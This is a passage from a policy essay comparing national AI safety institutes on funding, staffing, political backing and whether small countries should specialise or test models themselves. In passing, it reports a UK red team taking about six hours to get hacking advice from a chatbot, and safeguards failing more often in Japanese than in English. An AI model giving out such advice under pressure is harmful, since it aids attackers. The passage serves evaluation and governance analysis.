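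The effects of pay rules and funding are difficult to separate because a salary cap restricts even an institute with a large budget. The UK institute also belongs to a ministry, yet it has more than 100 technical staff. Pay may not be the only reason people join. Xander Davies, who leads one of its red teams, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express. His team recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and it shares its findings with the companies so they can fix the problems. An institute cannot offer that job, whatever the salary, if developers do not work with it. Japan's case may soon show how much pay rules matter, since its budget has grown but officials left higher salaries out of their plan.

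Institutes that rely on lent staff do so partly because they have little money and the lender pays the salaries. At the British cost per employee, the Japanese institute's ¥380 million budget for fiscal 2024 would have paid for about six people. Borrowing staff let it reach about 30 by early 2026.

Those people's skills depend on who lends them. Korea's first eight staff came from a research laboratory. Kenji Hiramoto of the Japan AI Safety Institute said in February 2026 that ministries had at first worked on policy while specialists from companies and national laboratories handled the technology. He said more people were now coming from ministries and from companies that use AI. These newcomers may improve the guides for hospitals or banks, but they are unlikely to know how to test a frontier model for cyber-attack skills.

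India is the clearest case for separating the effect of computing from the other causes. Its AI Mission has a large pool of shared GPUs but no institute to use them for testing, so computing alone is not enough. The Korean institute has very little computing and still runs tests. Computing seems to limit how difficult the tests can be and how often staff can repeat them. It matters less for closed models, which run on the developer's machines.

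The best evidence that political backing matters separately from funding comes from the United States. The US Center has received $10 million a year since 2024, so funding cannot explain what changed in 2026. That year it stopped publishing its assessments, lost a new director within days of hiring him in April and lost his successor a few months later, according to the Associated Press. The UK institute's loss of early access to some models in September 2026, and its recovery of that access a month later, also had nothing to do with its budget.

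In India, the effects of political backing and funding are impossible to separate. Ministers often praised the institute but gave it no budget line, and 20 months after the announcement the government had still not formally set it up. Weak commitment or a lack of money could explain the delay, and the small budget may itself be a sign of weak commitment.

Korea's institute has a legal basis and six people who test models. The UK institute has far more testers and no legal basis, so an institute doesn't need a law to hire many testers. A law could still help indirectly if it gave an institute its own budget and the power to hire, as Lee Jeong-heon has proposed in Korea. None of the six countries has tested this yet.

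Different aims are the strongest alternative to the funding explanation, because they could also account for the differences in budgets. The Centre for Future Generations observed in 2024 that governments had agreed to promote safe AI but that each interpreted for itself what an institute should do. Hiramoto said the Japanese institute's job was to serve developers who want to innovate with confidence and users who want to know which products they can trust. He also said that early international coordination would make it easier for Japanese companies to do business abroad.

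In its July 2026 overview, J-AISI still gives its main roles as supporting the government, acting as a hub for AI safety in Japan and helping to build international agreement. An institute with those roles would probably write many guides even with a British budget. The Cabinet Office now wants it to evaluate frontier models as well, but the institute's stated purpose also includes making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. A ministry that mainly wants guidance has no reason to ask for £60 million a year, so a small budget may result from modest aims.

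### How much six cases can show

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of this many causes, and the causes tend to occur together, as they did in Japan in December 2025. Governments that want a testing team usually give it money, computing power and a well-known leader at the same time, while governments that want a coordinator provide none of these.

Missing figures make it harder to judge how far funding explains the differences, because nobody can say how many people the Canadian and Singaporean institutes needed for their work, or what France's coordination costs. Some tests may also be secret. The UK institute withholds sensitive results, and an institute that withheld all of its results would look inactive.

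Korea, Canada and Singapore each fund their institutes at £5 million to £6 million a year, while Britain provides £60 million. Only Japan's one-off sum falls between these levels. No institute has yet worked for several years on £15 million or £20 million a year, which many governments could afford. Canada's second commitment may bring it part of the way there. Australia could provide another case. In November 2025 it promised A$29.9 million for an institute, according to the personal website hey.paris.

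Britain also differs from the six in ways that have little to do with public money. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, noted that both institutes are in countries with frontier AI companies. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, which gave the UK institute a local supply of experts and a natural partner. A government that matched the British budget might still not get the same access or staff.

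The evidence suggests that funding explains only part of the differences between the institutes. Money limits how many people an institute can employ and how demanding its tests can be, but the host body, the government's aims and the developers' cooperation matter more to whether it tests at all. Japan is the only case in which lack of money looks like a main reason for writing guidance, and the outcome there is not yet settled.

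### Was the British institute the right one to copy?

The funding explanation assumes that the other governments wanted, or should have wanted, an institute like Britain's. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports on an expert workshop in Oxford where participants suggested that an institute could evaluate models, develop standards or coordinate other organisations. A smaller country could choose one of these roles and do it well.

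#### The case for specialising

In its 2024 paper on the international network of AI safety institutes, CSIS wrote that members could save time, staff and money by agreeing on roles and avoiding duplicate research. It also warned that cooperation itself takes staff time and possibly money. This burden is greatest for the smallest offices, so even a specialised institute needs enough people to attend the meetings and do its share.

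Languages would suit Singapore as a speciality, research grants would suit Canada, the certification of security products would suit France and standards would suit Japan. Standards work needs experienced people but very little computing power. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), international work on AI standards has concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns, which may not be enough for other policy goals. A government with the right experts could help fill that gap. Members of the Japanese institute's standards team already chair two of the committees that draft national AI standards, and the institute took part in international meetings that set up a joint group on AI in finance.

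Another argument is that smaller countries overestimate their influence over frontier developers. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht doubts that governments will enforce demanding rules on these companies, because a developer that finds a rule too annoying can turn to the US administration. He thinks international agreements have achieved even less. Washington's restrictions on access in 2026 fit this view. If Leicht is right, a small country may gain more by protecting its own banks, hospitals and power stations than by trying to examine the next American model before its release.

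#### The case for a testing team in every country

CSIS also argued in the same paper that governments need in-house capacity for research, testing and guidance because AI develops so fast. Elizabeth Kelly, who then led the American institute, said that the three should reinforce each other. Testers find out which methods fail, researchers improve them, and the guidance then rests on methods that people have used. Japan's experience supports her view. Its institute began by writing guides, which companies struggled to turn into test questions and data. An institute with its own testers would probably have noticed the problem while writing the first guide.

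CSIS compared the institutes with the American agency that crash-tests cars and rates them with up to five stars. The comparison can also be used to argue that one good laboratory could serve many countries, but AI models behave less uniformly across countries than cars do in a crash. In the network's joint tests, one model's safeguards failed more than twice as often in Japanese as in English, so a country that relied on English-language results could badly misjudge the risk to its own users.

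National security is another reason for a government to test models itself. Government institutes can use secret information that AI companies do not have, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a particular dam will not want to reveal the dam's weaknesses to a foreign institute or to the company that made the model. Rudra Chaudhuri makes a similar argument for India, whose armed forces would otherwise have to trust the seller's tests.

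Chaudhuri's position also suggests that the two sides are closer than they look, because the Indian institute he wants would both test models itself and specialise. Araujo and colleagues cited his 2024 essay *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* when they noted that Indian debate put health, education and agriculture first while accepting that safety mattered. By 2026 he was urgently calling for an institute with its own testers, partly to check how models work in Indian languages.

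#### Replies

The usual objection to national testers is that too many could make matters worse. CEPA noted that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also set up institutes, and warned that companies could face competing standards. The risk is smaller when institutes have no legal powers, because companies can ignore their results. It would grow if governments made their own institutes' tests compulsory.

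Testing is also becoming more expensive. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that checking an agent's final result is not enough. An agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake in the process, which a tester finds only by reading every step. A team large enough to test models with lists of questions and answers may be too small for this work. Without access to unreleased models, it would also spend much of its time repeating tests that larger institutes had already run.

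Specialising has a weakness too, because it lets others decide what a country gets to know. Thurnherr recommended that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. This is sensible for the two institutes, since some results could help an attacker. But a country without testers would then learn about the most serious dangers only when Britain or the United States chose to tell it.

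As a compromise, institutes could run tests together but interpret the results separately. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the UK institute and the EU's AI Office, proposes joint tests of models after release, clear rules on who evaluates which systems, and mutual recognition of results. It also suggests that both bodies interpret the same results separately when a method is uncertain, and it lists tests that need sensitive information or special access to a model separately from the shared work. The paper concerns two large organisations, but this division could suit a small one even better, because interpreting a test takes a few skilled people and very little computing power.

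Those people would need practice, however. In the network's multilingual exercise, staff discovered only by reading the answers that the automated judge had missed many refusals and unsafe replies. Someone who has never run a test is less likely to suspect such errors in another institute's report. Korea's six testers are probably enough to maintain that skill if the institute can replace those who leave.

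Britain may also change the voluntary testing arrangement that other countries copied. Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps the country in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but that its position is delicate as calls for regulation grow. Companies have let it test their models partly because it cannot punish them. If Parliament let it block a release, developers might voluntarily share less with it, and companies could also become more cautious with institutes abroad that rely on the same goodwill.
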